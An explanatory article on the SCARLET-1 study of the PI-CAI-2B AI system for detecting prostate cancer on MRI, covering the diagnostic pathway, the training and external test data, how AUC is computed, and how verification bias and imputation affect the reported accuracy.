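# The October 2026 SCARLET-1 study of AI for detecting prostate cancer on MRI

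## What was reported, and how prostate cancer is diagnosed with MRI

SCARLET-1 is an international study of PI-CAI-2B, an artificial intelligence (AI) system for detecting prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Anindo Saha of Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and colleagues published it in the journal *Radiology* in October 2026. The study used 22,445 existing examinations of 21,252 men from 22 countries. The researchers trained the system on most of the scans, then tested it on three groups of men from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen man with the cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen man without it. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist Assessment* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 in the PRIME trial, among 476 men whose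 doctors already suspected cancer. In two screening trials it was 0.89 (STHLM3-MRI, 1,108 men) and 0.84 (IP1-PROSTAGRAM, 390 men). The researchers concluded that the system performed comparably to radiologists in routine care. Radboud's press release, which ZorgKrant.nl published in November as *Prostaatkanker nauwkeurig opgespoord door AI*, adds that results differed widely between hospitals and that such systems are not yet available in clinical practice.

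The value of these figures depends on what happens to a man before and after his scan, and on which cancers his doctors aim to find.

### From a blood test to a diagnosis

Suppose a man of 66, the median age in the study, feels well and has a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes and that leaks into the blood in small amounts. Cancer raises the level, but so do infection and the benign enlargement that is common at his age. His result is 5 nanograms per millilitre, which is high enough to raise suspicion but not to diagnose cancer. According to the European Association of Urology's pocket guideline (EAU, 2026), doctors usually suspect prostate cancer because of the PSA level or an abnormal rectal examination, but a diagnosis requires examining tissue under a microscope. The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection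 on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), set the threshold for a raised PSA at 3 nanograms per millilitre. Men also qualified if they had an abnormal rectal examination or a raised Stockholm3 score, a risk estimate that combines PSA with other blood markers and clinical details.

His next step is an MRI scan. The full version, multiparametric MRI, combines three kinds of image. T2-weighted images show the anatomy of the gland. Diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves through the tissue, and the tightly packed cells of a tumour restrict that movement. For the third kind, staff inject a contrast agent and track the blood flow. Biparametric MRI leaves out the injection, which makes the scan shorter and cheaper. According to the trade report *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*, the PRIME trial found the shorter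 scan as accurate as the usual one, which takes 30 to 40 minutes. PI-CAI-2B uses biparametric images.

A radiologist then scores each suspicious area on PI-RADS, the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System. According to *How to Read Your Prostate MRI Report*, a guide for patients from two American radiology societies, the likelihood of a clinically significant cancer is very low at a score of 1, low at 2, intermediate at 3, high at 4 and very high at 5. The highest score in the gland determines what happens next. In ordinary diagnosis, a score of 3 or more counts as a positive scan. For screening, where most men are healthy, experts recommend a cut-off of 4. Even a score of 4 does not confirm cancer. *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* (2025), from the committee that maintains PI-RADS, puts the cancer detection rate at 40 to 70% for lesions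 with a score of 4 or higher.

The man in the example has an area with a score of 4, and his urologist proposes a biopsy. In a targeted biopsy, the urologist steers the needle to the area the radiologist marked. In a systematic biopsy, the urologist takes samples from every part of the gland in a fixed pattern, whatever the scan showed. Under the SCARLET-1 protocol, a targeted biopsy meant two to four cores of tissue per lesion, and a systematic biopsy meant six to 16 cores in total. Many men have both in one session. The needle passes through the wall of the rectum or through the skin behind the scrotum. Soreness and blood in the urine or semen are common afterwards. Infection is less common, but some men need hospital treatment for it.

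A pathologist examines the cores and grades any cancer by how far its growth pattern departs from that of normal glands. The pathologist gives the patterns numbers and adds two of them to obtain the Gleason score, which in practice runs from 6 to 10. The Gleason grade groups put these scores on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Grade group | Gleason score | Status in SCARLET-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | clinically insignificant |
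| 2 | 7 (3 + 4) | clinically significant |
| 3 | 7 (4 + 3) | clinically significant |
| 4 | 8 | clinically significant |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | clinically significant |

PI-RADS scores also run from 1 to 5, but they express a radiologist's suspicion before anyone has examined tissue, so a PI-RADS score of 4 does not predict grade group 4. Radboudumc (2020), announcing an AI system for grading biopsies, called the pathologist's scoring subjective and noted that a man's treatment may depend on who examines his tissue. Under the SCARLET-1 protocol, the higher grade counted when a targeted and a systematic biopsy gave different grades.

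### Cancers that are better left unfound

If the AI system flags a man and the pathologist finds only grade group 1 cancer, SCARLET-1 counts the result as a false positive. This is consistent with the EAU's stated aim for the whole pathway, which is to find significant cancer in time while leaving insignificant cancer undetected.

Grade group 1 cancer grows slowly and very rarely spreads. Radboudumc said that more men die with prostate cancer than from it. But a diagnosis usually starts years of surveillance with blood tests, scans and further biopsies. Some men choose surgery or radiotherapy instead, which can leave them incontinent or impotent, with little or no gain in life expectancy. Doctors keep watching these men in large part because a biopsy needle can hit a patch of grade group 1 and miss a more serious cancer beside it.

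MRI became part of the pathway largely because it shifted this balance. In the PRECISION trial, researchers assigned men either to MRI with targeted biopsy or to the older practice of systematic biopsy for everyone. As summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a 2026 comparison of commercial software with a radiologist, the share of men found to have clinically significant cancer was 12 percentage points higher with MRI, and the share found to have low-risk cancer was 13 points lower. In the MRI group, 28% of men avoided a biopsy because their scans were negative.

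Skipping biopsy after a negative MRI risks missing a cancer, but for most men the risk is worth taking. Saha and colleagues put the probability of clinically significant cancer after a negative MRI at 3%, drawing on earlier trials and on a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 7,321 patients. At that rate, 100 biopsies would find three significant cancers, and the other 97 men would undergo the procedure without benefit. The 3% is an average, and the risk is higher for a man with a strong family history or a high PSA for the size of his prostate. His urologist may advise a biopsy despite the negative scan.

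Under this policy, researchers don't learn which men with negative scans had cancer. According to the protocol, 33% of the men in PRIME, 59% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM and 67% in STHLM3-MRI had a negative scan and no biopsy or follow-up to confirm it. The resulting distortion, called verification bias, affects every accuracy figure in SCARLET-1.

Saha and colleagues cite European, British and American guidelines as recommending MRI before biopsy, but the American wording is weaker. Under the American Urological Association's *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2026), which the association's board approved in February, clinicians "may" use MRI before a first biopsy to find more cancers of grade group 2 or higher. The association raised its rating of the evidence for this statement from grade B to grade A (Guideline Central, 2026), but MRI remains optional.

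The guidelines differ more on what to do after the scan, according to a 2023 comparison in AUANews. The EAU accepted omitting the biopsy after a negative MRI, though only as a weak recommendation, and advised targeted biopsy alone after a positive one. The AUA advised a systematic biopsy for men at elevated risk even when the scan was negative, and favoured adding systematic cores to targeted ones. *AUA Announces Updates to the Early Detection of Prostate Cancer Guideline* reports that the association has since revised its text on systematic biopsy. The same AI result will lead to different numbers of biopsies where doctors follow different guidelines.

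### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

The results of such a test depend on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of tested men who have the cancer. Sensitivity is the share of men with the cancer whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of men without it whom the test clears.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men with a prevalence of 30%, which Saha and colleagues assumed for PRIME, 300 have clinically significant cancer and 700 do not. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% would flag 270 of the 300 and miss 30. It would clear 420 of the 700 and wrongly flag 280. If every flagged man had a biopsy, there would be 550 biopsies, and about half would find clinically significant cancer. Radiologists have performed at close to this sensitivity and specificity. In PI-CAI, a 2024 study by the same research group, 62 radiologists reached a sensitivity of 89.4%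 and a specificity of 57.7% when a PI-RADS score of 3 or more counted as positive.

Now take the same test to 1,000 men from the general population, with a prevalence of 4%, the protocol's figure for IP1-PROSTAGRAM. Only 40 men have the cancer. The test finds 36 of them, but it also flags 384 of the 960 men without it, and about one biopsy in twelve is of use. Neither sensitivity nor specificity has changed. This is why screening programmes prefer the stricter cut-off of PI-RADS 4. At that cut-off the 62 radiologists recognised about 85% of the cancers and cleared about 72% of the other men. For the screening group in the example this would mean some 265 false alarms instead of 384, at the price of about two more missed cancers. (The arithmetic assumes that readers would do equally well in both populations, which is not a given, since cancers in screening tend to be smaller.)

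### Why hospitals want AI for this task

Saha's colleague Jasper Twilt presented SCARLET-1 at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in December 2025. *Can AI MRI support population-based screening for prostate cancer?* (Ridley, 2025) quoted a summary in which the researchers hoped that AI would relieve a growing workload, prevent overdiagnosis and make hospitals less dependent on expert readers.

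About a million men a year are diagnosed with clinically significant prostate cancer, and about 300,000 die of it, according to Saha and colleagues' protocol. In 2024 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* projected that annual cases would double within 20 years. That would bring the total to about three million, including low-risk cancers, according to ZorgKrant.nl. Most men who have an MRI turn out not to have significant cancer, so there are several scans to read for each diagnosis, and a screening programme would add many more.

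Radboudumc's *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists* (2024) describes a shortage of radiologists with the necessary experience at a time when men at higher risk routinely get a scan. *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* cites projections of a shortfall of around 40% in the radiology workforce within a few years. The projections depend on assumptions about demand and training that can easily change, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but a growing shortage seems likely. Shorter scans will not help and may worsen the shortage, because a scanner that handles more men per day produces more images for the same radiologists to read.

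*Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review of American practice, notes that radiologists still disagree despite PI-RADS, and that their results depend on image quality and expertise. In the PI-CAI study, 62 radiologists from 20 countries produced 6,174 readings of 400 examinations, with a median of 18 radiologists per examination. Saha and colleagues compared all possible pairs of readers and found that two radiologists agreed in 73.4% of cases on whether a scan was positive, meaning PI-RADS 3 or higher. Even if they had flagged men at random, at the same rate, they would have agreed about 51% of the time.

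Most of the disagreement between readers concerned men without clinically significant cancer. Pairs of readers agreed in 88.7% of cases where it was present and 65.8% of cases where it was absent. For about one in three men without it, whether he would have a biopsy therefore depended on which of two radiologists read his scan.

Software could remove this element of chance, since the same program gives the same images the same score every time. But that score can still be wrong, and a flaw in a widely used program would affect patients at every hospital that installed it, rather than just one radiologist's patients.

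The PI-CAI study also suggested that software might be more accurate. UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025) reports that the study's AI system produced half as many false positives as the radiologists while finding the same share of cancers. But the scans came from four large centres in the Netherlands and Norway, which used scanners from two manufacturers. Saha and colleagues acknowledged in the SCARLET-1 protocol that nobody had confirmed similar performance in screening, in clinics with poorer images or in an ethnically mixed population.

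## The AI system and the patients it was trained and tested on

The AI system in the 2024 PI-CAI study, now called PI-CAI-1, took half an hour to process one examination and was trained on scans from three Dutch centres. For SCARLET-1, Saha and colleagues built a faster successor, PI-CAI-2B, and trained it on twice as many scans, from 14 countries.

### From three images to a score

PI-CAI-2B needs the T2-weighted image and two images from the diffusion scan of a biparametric examination. Tumours tend to appear bright on the high b-value image, which has strong diffusion weighting, and dark on the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) map, which software calculates from several diffusion images.

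*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a study at University College London Hospitals that will use PI-CAI-2B, describes how the system processes MRI images. Software first outlines the prostate on the T2-weighted image, then aligns the two diffusion images with it, because the prostate can shift between scans. It crops all three images to a box around the prostate, with a 10-millimetre margin, and converts them to a standard resolution and brightness scale. A neural network with about a billion parameters then estimates the likelihood of clinically significant cancer in each voxel (three-dimensional pixel). The developers trained five versions of this network, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and the system averages their results.

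To turn this map of likelihoods into scores, Huang and colleagues set every likelihood below 0.1 to zero, which leaves separate clusters of voxels. Each cluster is a possible lesion, and its score is the average likelihood of its voxels. The patient's score is that of his highest-scoring lesion. If the 66-year-old man's scan left two clusters, with averages of 0.62 and 0.18, his lesions would score 62 and 18 on the 0-to-100 scale that Saha and colleagues use, and he would score 62.

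This does not mean that he has a 62% chance of cancer. Huang and colleagues plan to recalibrate the scores on their own patients before reading them as probabilities. The score also doesn't show whether the system marked the right area. Suppose a man has cancer on the left side of the prostate, and the system gives him a high score but marks only a harmless area on the right. SCARLET-1 would still count his score as correct, because all the accuracy measures in its protocol are based on the patient's score. A targeted biopsy of the marked area would miss the cancer.

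### One algorithm instead of five

PI-CAI-1 came out of a public competition with over 1,500 participants from 50 countries, according to UroToday. Saha and colleagues combined the five best algorithms and gave them equal weight. The teams worked mainly at the University of Sydney, the University of Science and Technology in Hefei, Istanbul Technical University, Stanford University and Guerbet Research, part of a French company that makes contrast agents. Each algorithm was itself a collection of neural networks, which made the whole expensive to run:

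| | PI-CAI-1 | PI-CAI-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | five teams' algorithms | one updated algorithm |
| Time per examination | 30.5 minutes on average | 4 to 7 minutes (estimate) |
| Training time on graphics processors | thousands of hours | 800 hours |
| Training examinations | 9,107 | 18,371 |

At these speeds, one processor running day and night could handle about 47 examinations a day with PI-CAI-1 and between 200 and 360 with PI-CAI-2B. Either would be enough for most single hospitals, but the difference would matter for a national screening programme.

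The researchers kept Guerbet's algorithm, which had won the competition. *DataScientX (N. Debs, A. Routier, et al.; France) algorithm trained on PI-CAI* describes the original version. One network outlined the prostate, and another outlined possible lesions. The team trained the lesion network to mark too much tissue rather than too little. A detector drew boxes around suspicious areas, and the software kept only the boxes that overlapped both an outlined lesion and the prostate. A formula then combined the lesion network's and detector's scores with the man's PSA density (his PSA level divided by his prostate volume).

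The original version did not align the images, and its developers warned that it could make faulty predictions when they were misaligned. PI-CAI-2B addresses this with a registration step. Its lesion network is also far larger than the old one, which had about 31 million parameters. Huang and colleagues mention no separate detector. Saha and colleagues made the updates in a project named SCALE, whose paper was still in preparation when they wrote the SCARLET-1 protocol. PI-CAI-2B has changed so much that it is in effect a new system, so the accuracy of PI-CAI-1 in 2024 is weak evidence of how accurate PI-CAI-2B is.

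Guerbet has a commercial interest in this technology. Imaging Technology News quoted a Guerbet executive on a non-exclusive licence that would let another company, Intrasense, market a product containing Guerbet's prostate algorithm in 2024. Such a product may not contain PI-CAI-2B, so a hospital should check which version it is buying before relying on the SCARLET-1 figures. The SCARLET-1 protocol lists 29 authors, none with a Guerbet affiliation. But the Radboud team that led the study also helped organise the competition and develop the system.

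Outsiders can examine part of the system. The source code of Guerbet's competition entry is private, and PI-CAI's *Challenge Outcomes* links to public code for only one of the five winning teams, the one from Hefei. However, PI-CAI-2B's developers released the trained network and the software that prepares the images, so Huang and colleagues can run the system on their own patients without Guerbet's help.

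### Age, PSA and prostate volume

PI-CAI-1 used each man's age, PSA level and prostate volume as well as his images. The PI-CAI organisers had supplied this clinical information to every team. According to Huang and colleagues, the released version of PI-CAI-2B can combine its image score with clinical information or work on images alone. Neither their protocol nor the SCARLET-1 protocol specifies which configuration produced the SCARLET-1 results.

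A hospital would need to know whether the score already includes PSA, because if it does, a urologist who weighs the score and the PSA level together counts the same evidence twice. When a man had no PSA result, Guerbet's original algorithm substituted the average from its training data, so a man with a very high PSA could be scored as if his PSA were average.

It is also unclear how much such information adds to the images. Huang and colleagues cite some earlier studies that found a clear benefit and others that found no significant one. Their own study, whose protocol dates from November 2026, has no results yet. They expect to include about 7,171 examinations of 5,208 men. They will leave PI-CAI-2B's network unchanged and add small modules through which each item, such as PSA or family history, can raise or lower the network's signals. Items missing from a man's record will have no effect.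 They will compare the results with those from the images alone, and repeat the comparison in other groups, including the three from SCARLET-1 if they can get access to the screening data.

Most men in such a study had an MRI because their PSA was high, so differences in PSA among them are less informative than they would be in the general population. This is one reason to expect a modest gain from PSA. PSA could help more in a screening programme that began with MRI.

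### The training data

Almost half of the training examinations, 9,107, come from the PI-CAI study, in which three Dutch centres supplied the training scans. PI-CAI (2022) made 1,500 of these public. The other 9,264 training examinations are new. They come from a collection of scans made between 2012 and 2024 at hospitals in 22 cities in 13 countries. The collection includes patients from Guangzhou, Hanoi, Nairobi, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Two EU-funded projects, ProCAncer-I and COMFORT, gathered part of it, and eight independent centres supplied the rest.

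The PI-CAI scans came from nine types of scanner, all made by Siemens or Philips. The newer scans came from 34 types made by six vendors, including GE, Canon and United Imaging. The scans are spread unevenly across countries. Two of the eight independent centres are also Dutch, so Dutch hospitals supplied about half of all the training scans, and probably more.

The patients' ethnic mix is largely unknown. Only two American centres recorded ethnicity, for 2,435 examinations, or 12% of those set aside for training and internal testing. The training data may well be diverse, given where the hospitals are, but the number of Black and Asian men they include is unknown.

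Some of the labels are also uncertain. The researchers held back 1,000 examinations from the newer collection for testing, and 238 of these were negative scans without a biopsy. If the training scans from that collection are similar, about a quarter of them are labeled free of significant cancer only because a radiologist judged them to be. Any cancer the radiologist missed was labeled as healthy in the training data, which could teach the system to miss similar cancers.

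Hall reports the published total of 18,471 training examinations, but the protocol lists 18,371. The difference matches the 100 PI-CAI examinations that the developers used for tuning, or adjusting the system's settings. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* likewise counts 9,207 PI-CAI examinations for development, 100 more than the training set included.

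The study's 22,445 examinations included 2,000 for internal testing and 1,974 for external testing. The internal tests used new patients, but most of their hospitals had also supplied training data. Only the external tests, which used about 9% of the examinations, show how the system performs at unfamiliar hospitals.

### The three external groups

All three groups come from earlier clinical trials and represent different points at which a man might have an MRI. The last column gives the prevalence of clinically significant cancer that Saha and colleagues assumed when planning the analysis.

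| Group | Men | Role of MRI | Place | Dates of scans | Assumed prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | ordinary diagnosis | 18 cities in 11 countries | March 2023 to May 2024 | 30% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | screening, after a blood test | Stockholm | February 2018 to March 2020 | 17% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | screening, as a first test | London and Middlesex | October 2018 to May 2019 | 4% |

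PRIME, the trial of the shorter scan, enrolled men who had never had a prostate biopsy. Its hospitals were in Europe, Asia, Australia and the Americas, and used 14 types of scanner from three manufacturers. This makes it the most varied of the groups and the closest to everyday diagnosis, but the average city contributed only 26 men.

STHLM3-MRI was a randomised screening trial that compared the traditional approach, a PSA test followed by systematic biopsy, with a newer one in which a blood-based risk estimate and MRI determined who had a biopsy. The men in the SCARLET-1 group had an MRI only after a blood test had suggested a raised risk. They make up most of the men in the external tests, and their scans came from only two types of scanner.

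IP1-PROSTAGRAM tested PSA, MRI and ultrasound as ways to screen men in the general population. Because the study used MRI as a first test, most of the men had no particular reason to expect cancer. The protocol's general entry criteria, such as a PSA of at least 3, do not fit this group, and the assumed prevalence of 4% suggests that they did not apply. At that prevalence, about 16 of the 390 men would have clinically significant cancer. Huang and colleagues note that the small number of cancers limits the precision of any result. If the AI had scored a few of these cancers differently, the AUC of 0.84 could have changed noticeably.

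The protocol planned for 1,143 men in the STHLM3-MRI screening group and 391 in the IP1-PROSTAGRAM screening group, but the analysis included 35 fewer men from the first and one fewer from the second. Hall reports the final numbers but not the reason for the difference. The protocol allowed the researchers to exclude men who withdrew permission to use their data, had an earlier finding of prostate cancer, or had incomplete images or records, and any of these could explain it.

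The missing men are too few to change the result much. Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports that the AI system agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis for 974 of the 1,108 men in Stockholm, or 87.9%. That diagnosis is the biopsy result if there is one, and otherwise the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. If the system had been wrong about all 35 missing men, agreement would have been 85.2%.

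### How external the tests were

The hospitals in the external tests were new to the system. Saha and colleagues count 26 cities for training and internal testing, 20 for external testing and 46 in total, so no city was in both groups. The equivalent counts for countries are 14, 12 and 22, so eight of the 12 countries in the external tests had supplied no training data. This was a much harder test than the one used for PI-CAI-1 in 2024, when most of the test patients came from the same centres as the training data.

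In other respects the tests were easier than they may appear. Siemens, Philips and GE made all the scanners in the external groups, and the training data included scans from all three, so the results do not show how the system performs on other makes. No external hospital was in Africa. The external scans were also no newer than the training data, which run to October 2024, so the tests could not show whether performance declines as scanners and patients change.

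Trials also tend to produce better images than ordinary clinics because staff usually follow an agreed scanning procedure. The SCARLET-1 protocol describes both screening groups as "standardized". The researchers then removed examinations in which part of the prostate lay outside the picture or an image was missing, so the published accuracy does not count these as failures. Excluding them was reasonable, since the system cannot process them properly, but a hospital that buys the system would still need a radiologist to read such scans.

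The team was less independent than the hospitals. Investigators from all three parent trials co-wrote the SCARLET-1 protocol, including Veeru Kasivisvanathan of PRIME, Tobias Nordström of STHLM3-MRI and Hashim Ahmed of IP1-PROSTAGRAM. This is normal when researchers share trial data, and it brings in people who know the patients' records well, but it also means that the people who ran the external tests had a stake in the project. The new London study will not be fully independent either, because three of its authors, including Kasivisvanathan, also worked on the SCARLET-1 protocol.

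The most important restriction for a hospital may be the exclusion of men with any earlier finding of prostate cancer, even grade group 1. These men's surveillance scans are part of the workload that hospitals hope to reduce. In *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, Hall (2026) reports that a different AI program had an AUC of 0.81 across 600 patients but a significantly lower AUC among men under surveillance. PI-CAI-2B might do better, but SCARLET-1's external results give no basis for using it in these men. Huang and colleagues include these men in their study, which should provide some of the missing evidence.

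## What an AUC of 89 percent means

Hall opened his report on SCARLET-1 with an AUC of 89 percent, or 0.89, from the Stockholm screening group. If one man with clinically significant cancer and one man without it were picked at random from that group, PI-CAI-2B would give the first man the higher score about 89 times in 100.

### Counting pairs

Suppose seven men have had a scan and a biopsy. Three have clinically significant cancer, and the system gave them scores of 90, 70 and 40. The other four scored 60, 30, 20 and 10. Pairing each man who has it with each man who doesn't makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The men with 90 and 70 scored higher than all four men without it, which makes eight correct pairs. The man with 40 scored higher than three of them, which makes three more. The system ranks 11 of the 12 correctly, so its AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

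An AUC of 1 means the program ranked every pair correctly, while a program that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.92 if the system halved all seven. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that a threshold that works at one hospital will work at another. If one hospital's scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC there would not change, but a fixed threshold would miss more cancers.

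### The area under the curve

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A result counts as positive if its score is above a threshold called the operating point, and each operating point gives one sensitivity and one specificity. The ROC curve plots the sensitivity at every operating point against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity.

For the seven men, start with a threshold so high that the system flags nobody, then lower it one man at a time:

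| Lowest score flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 70 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 30 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 20 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises by a third for each man with cancer and moves right by a quarter for each man without it. Its height is 2/3 over the first quarter of the graph's width, an area of 2/12, and 1 over the other three quarters, an area of 9/12. The total is 11/12, the same as before. The two methods always agree, because the graph divides into 12 equal rectangles, one for each pair, and a rectangle lies under the curve only if the man with cancer has the higher score.

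The AUC summarizes performance across every threshold, including many that no hospital would use. So two systems can have the same AUC and perform differently at the threshold a hospital chooses.

### Two common misreadings

The share of cancers an AI system finds depends on the threshold used, so an AUC of 89 percent does not mean that it finds 89% of them. In their protocol, Saha and colleagues simulated AI systems of varying quality on 1,000 imaginary men, 300 of whom had clinically significant cancer. At a lenient threshold, the system with an AUC of 0.90 had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 57%, so it would miss 15 cancers. At a stricter threshold, both were about 82%, and it would miss about 54. In the real study, PI-CAI-2B's sensitivity was only 73 to 76% at one strict threshold, according to Hall.

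An AUC of 89% also doesn't mean that the system diagnoses 89% of men correctly. Yesil reports both the AUC and the share of men for whom the system agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis. IP1-PROSTAGRAM had the lowest AUC, 0.84, but its agreement of 87.7% was almost the same as Stockholm's 87.9%. PRIME had a higher AUC than IP1-PROSTAGRAM, 0.86, but lower agreement, 83.0%. Agreement depends on the threshold and on the share of men who have cancer. If 4% of the men in IP1-PROSTAGRAM had cancer, as the protocol assumed, a program that cleared every man would be right about 96% of them but have an AUC of 0.5.

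The AUC also doesn't measure the share of flagged men who have cancer. In the earlier example, lowering the prevalence from 30% to 4% cut that share from about half to one in twelve, but would leave the AUC unchanged. A precision-recall curve, which plots that share against the sensitivity, would show the difference. *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* calls for both ROC and precision-recall curves.

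Every clinically significant cancer counts equally in the AUC. Ranking a man with grade group 5 cancer too low reduces the AUC no more than making the same mistake with a man who has grade group 2 cancer, though the consequences may be far worse for the man with grade group 5.

### The three results

Hall and Yesil report the AUCs without confidence intervals. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty if the prevalences in the protocol are about right:

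| Group | AUC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| STHLM3-MRI (1,108 men) | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| PRIME (476 men) | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (390 men) | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.96 |

The headline AUC of 0.89 is the highest of the three. The 0.86 from PRIME is the most relevant figure for a hospital that scans men because their doctors suspect cancer. The relevant figure for a screening programme that begins with MRI is 0.84, but it is based on only about 16 cancers, so the true value could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

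A difference of 0.05 between two AUCs would matter if it were real. In the protocol's simulations, a system with an AUC of 0.85 missed 30 of the 300 cancers at the lenient threshold, and one with an AUC of 0.90 missed 15. But chance alone could explain the gap between the IP1-PROSTAGRAM and Stockholm AUCs, because the interval for IP1-PROSTAGRAM is so wide.

The groups also differ in ways that would affect any system's AUC. Small cancers are harder than large ones to rank above other findings, and inflamed prostates are harder than normal ones to rank below cancers. The other AI program that Hall described had a lower AUC among men under surveillance, which fits this pattern. All the Stockholm scans came from one city and two types of scanner, which may have made the task easier than in PRIME.

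If PRIME's 18 cities had contributed equally, about 94% of the pairs would consist of men from different cities. A hospital needs the system to rank its own patients correctly, which a pooled AUC measures only indirectly. The system did very well at 32% of hospitals and less well at 28%, according to *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat* (van den Elsen, 2026).

### Men without a biopsy

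Men with a negative MRI seldom have a biopsy. This causes verification bias, which can raise or lower the AUC, as the seven men in the example show.

Suppose the man who scored 10 never had a biopsy and has a cancer that the radiologist missed. The men with cancer then have scores of 90, 70, 40 and 10, and the others have 60, 30 and 20. Only eight of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.67. If the man who scored 60 has the missed cancer instead, his apparent false alarm was a correct warning. All 12 pairs are then in the right order, and the AUC rises to 1.

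The first kind of error is probably more common. A cancer that a radiologist cannot see is likely to be hard for the AI system to detect too, since both work from the same scan and the system learned partly from radiologists' judgments. Researchers who counted every unbiopsied man as free of cancer would therefore probably overestimate the AUC.

Some researchers still assume that unbiopsied men with a negative MRI had no cancer. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* did so when it validated a program called Pi on 252 patients from six sites. The assumption has some support, because 90.4% of those unbiopsied men had a low PSA level for the size of their prostate. Pi had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95. But such a comparison favours any radiologist whose reading determined who had a biopsy. When the radiologist misses a cancer and the man has no biopsy, the miss counts as a correct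 negative, and the software gets a false positive if it flags him.

Leaving these men out creates other problems. In Stockholm, it would have removed 765 of the 1,143 men in the protocol. Most of the remaining men would have suspicious scans, and they are harder to rank than men with clear scans, so the AUC would probably be too low. The sensitivity would be too high because the cancers that radiologists missed would not count.

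Saha and colleagues cited verification bias as a reason not to make diagnostic accuracy the study's main measure. They made the AUC a secondary measure and planned to correct it for this bias.

### Filling in the missing diagnoses

The planned correction uses multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with many plausible ones. It starts from the average risk of 3% after a negative MRI. A statistical model then adjusts this risk for each unverified man according to his age and PSA level. Saha and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examinations from the PI-CAI study, all with a confirmed diagnosis.

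The software next creates 100 versions of the data. In each, it randomly assigns every unverified man a diagnosis based on his risk, so a man with a 3% risk has cancer in about three versions. The researchers calculate the AUC in each version and report the average.

The confidence interval has to reflect both the limited number of patients and the guessed diagnoses. The formula for the total variance is

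T = B(1 + 1/m) + U

where m is the number of versions, here 100. U is the average variance of the AUC within a version, which depends mainly on the number of patients. B is the variance between the 100 AUCs, which arises because the diagnoses differ. The factor 1 + 1/m, here 1.01, allows for the fact that the researchers drew 100 versions rather than infinitely many.

Suppose U is 0.0004 and B is 0.0001. Then T is 0.000501, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0224. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.044 on either side of the AUC, compared with the 0.039 it would extend if the researchers had treated one set of guesses as fact.

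This interval does not include uncertainty about the 3% starting risk. All 100 versions assume this same risk, so if the true risk is 1% or 6%, they are all wrong in the same direction, and B does not reflect the error.

### What happens if the 3 percent is wrong

Without the adjustment for age and PSA, the protocol's counts imply about 23 imputed cancers in Stockholm (3% of 765 unverified men), about seven in IP1-PROSTAGRAM (3% of 229) and about five in PRIME (3% of 156).

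The planned imputation model assigns cancers using age and PSA, but not the AI score. Unless the score itself reflects age and PSA, the model assigns them regardless of score. A man with an imputed cancer will then score higher than a man without cancer only about half the time, or slightly less, because biopsied men without cancer tend to have more suspicious scans. The imputed cancers therefore pull the AUC towards 0.5.

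A hypothetical system might have an AUC of 0.90 for confirmed cancers. At the assumed prevalence of 17%, Stockholm would have about 194 confirmed cancers. Adding 23 imputed cancers with an AUC of 0.50 lowers the overall AUC to (194 × 0.90 + 23 × 0.50) / 217, or 0.86. The table repeats the calculation for all three groups and for other risks after a negative MRI. It treats the assumed prevalences as the share of men with confirmed cancer.

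| Group | Confirmed cancers | Imputed cancers at 3% | AUC at 1% | AUC at 3% | AUC at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 143 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| STHLM3-MRI | 194 | 23 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 16 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The assumption hardly matters in PRIME, and in Stockholm it matters about as much as the sampling error. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, nearly a third of the cancers would be imputed, so the same system could look good or poor depending on the assumed value, which nobody measured in these men.

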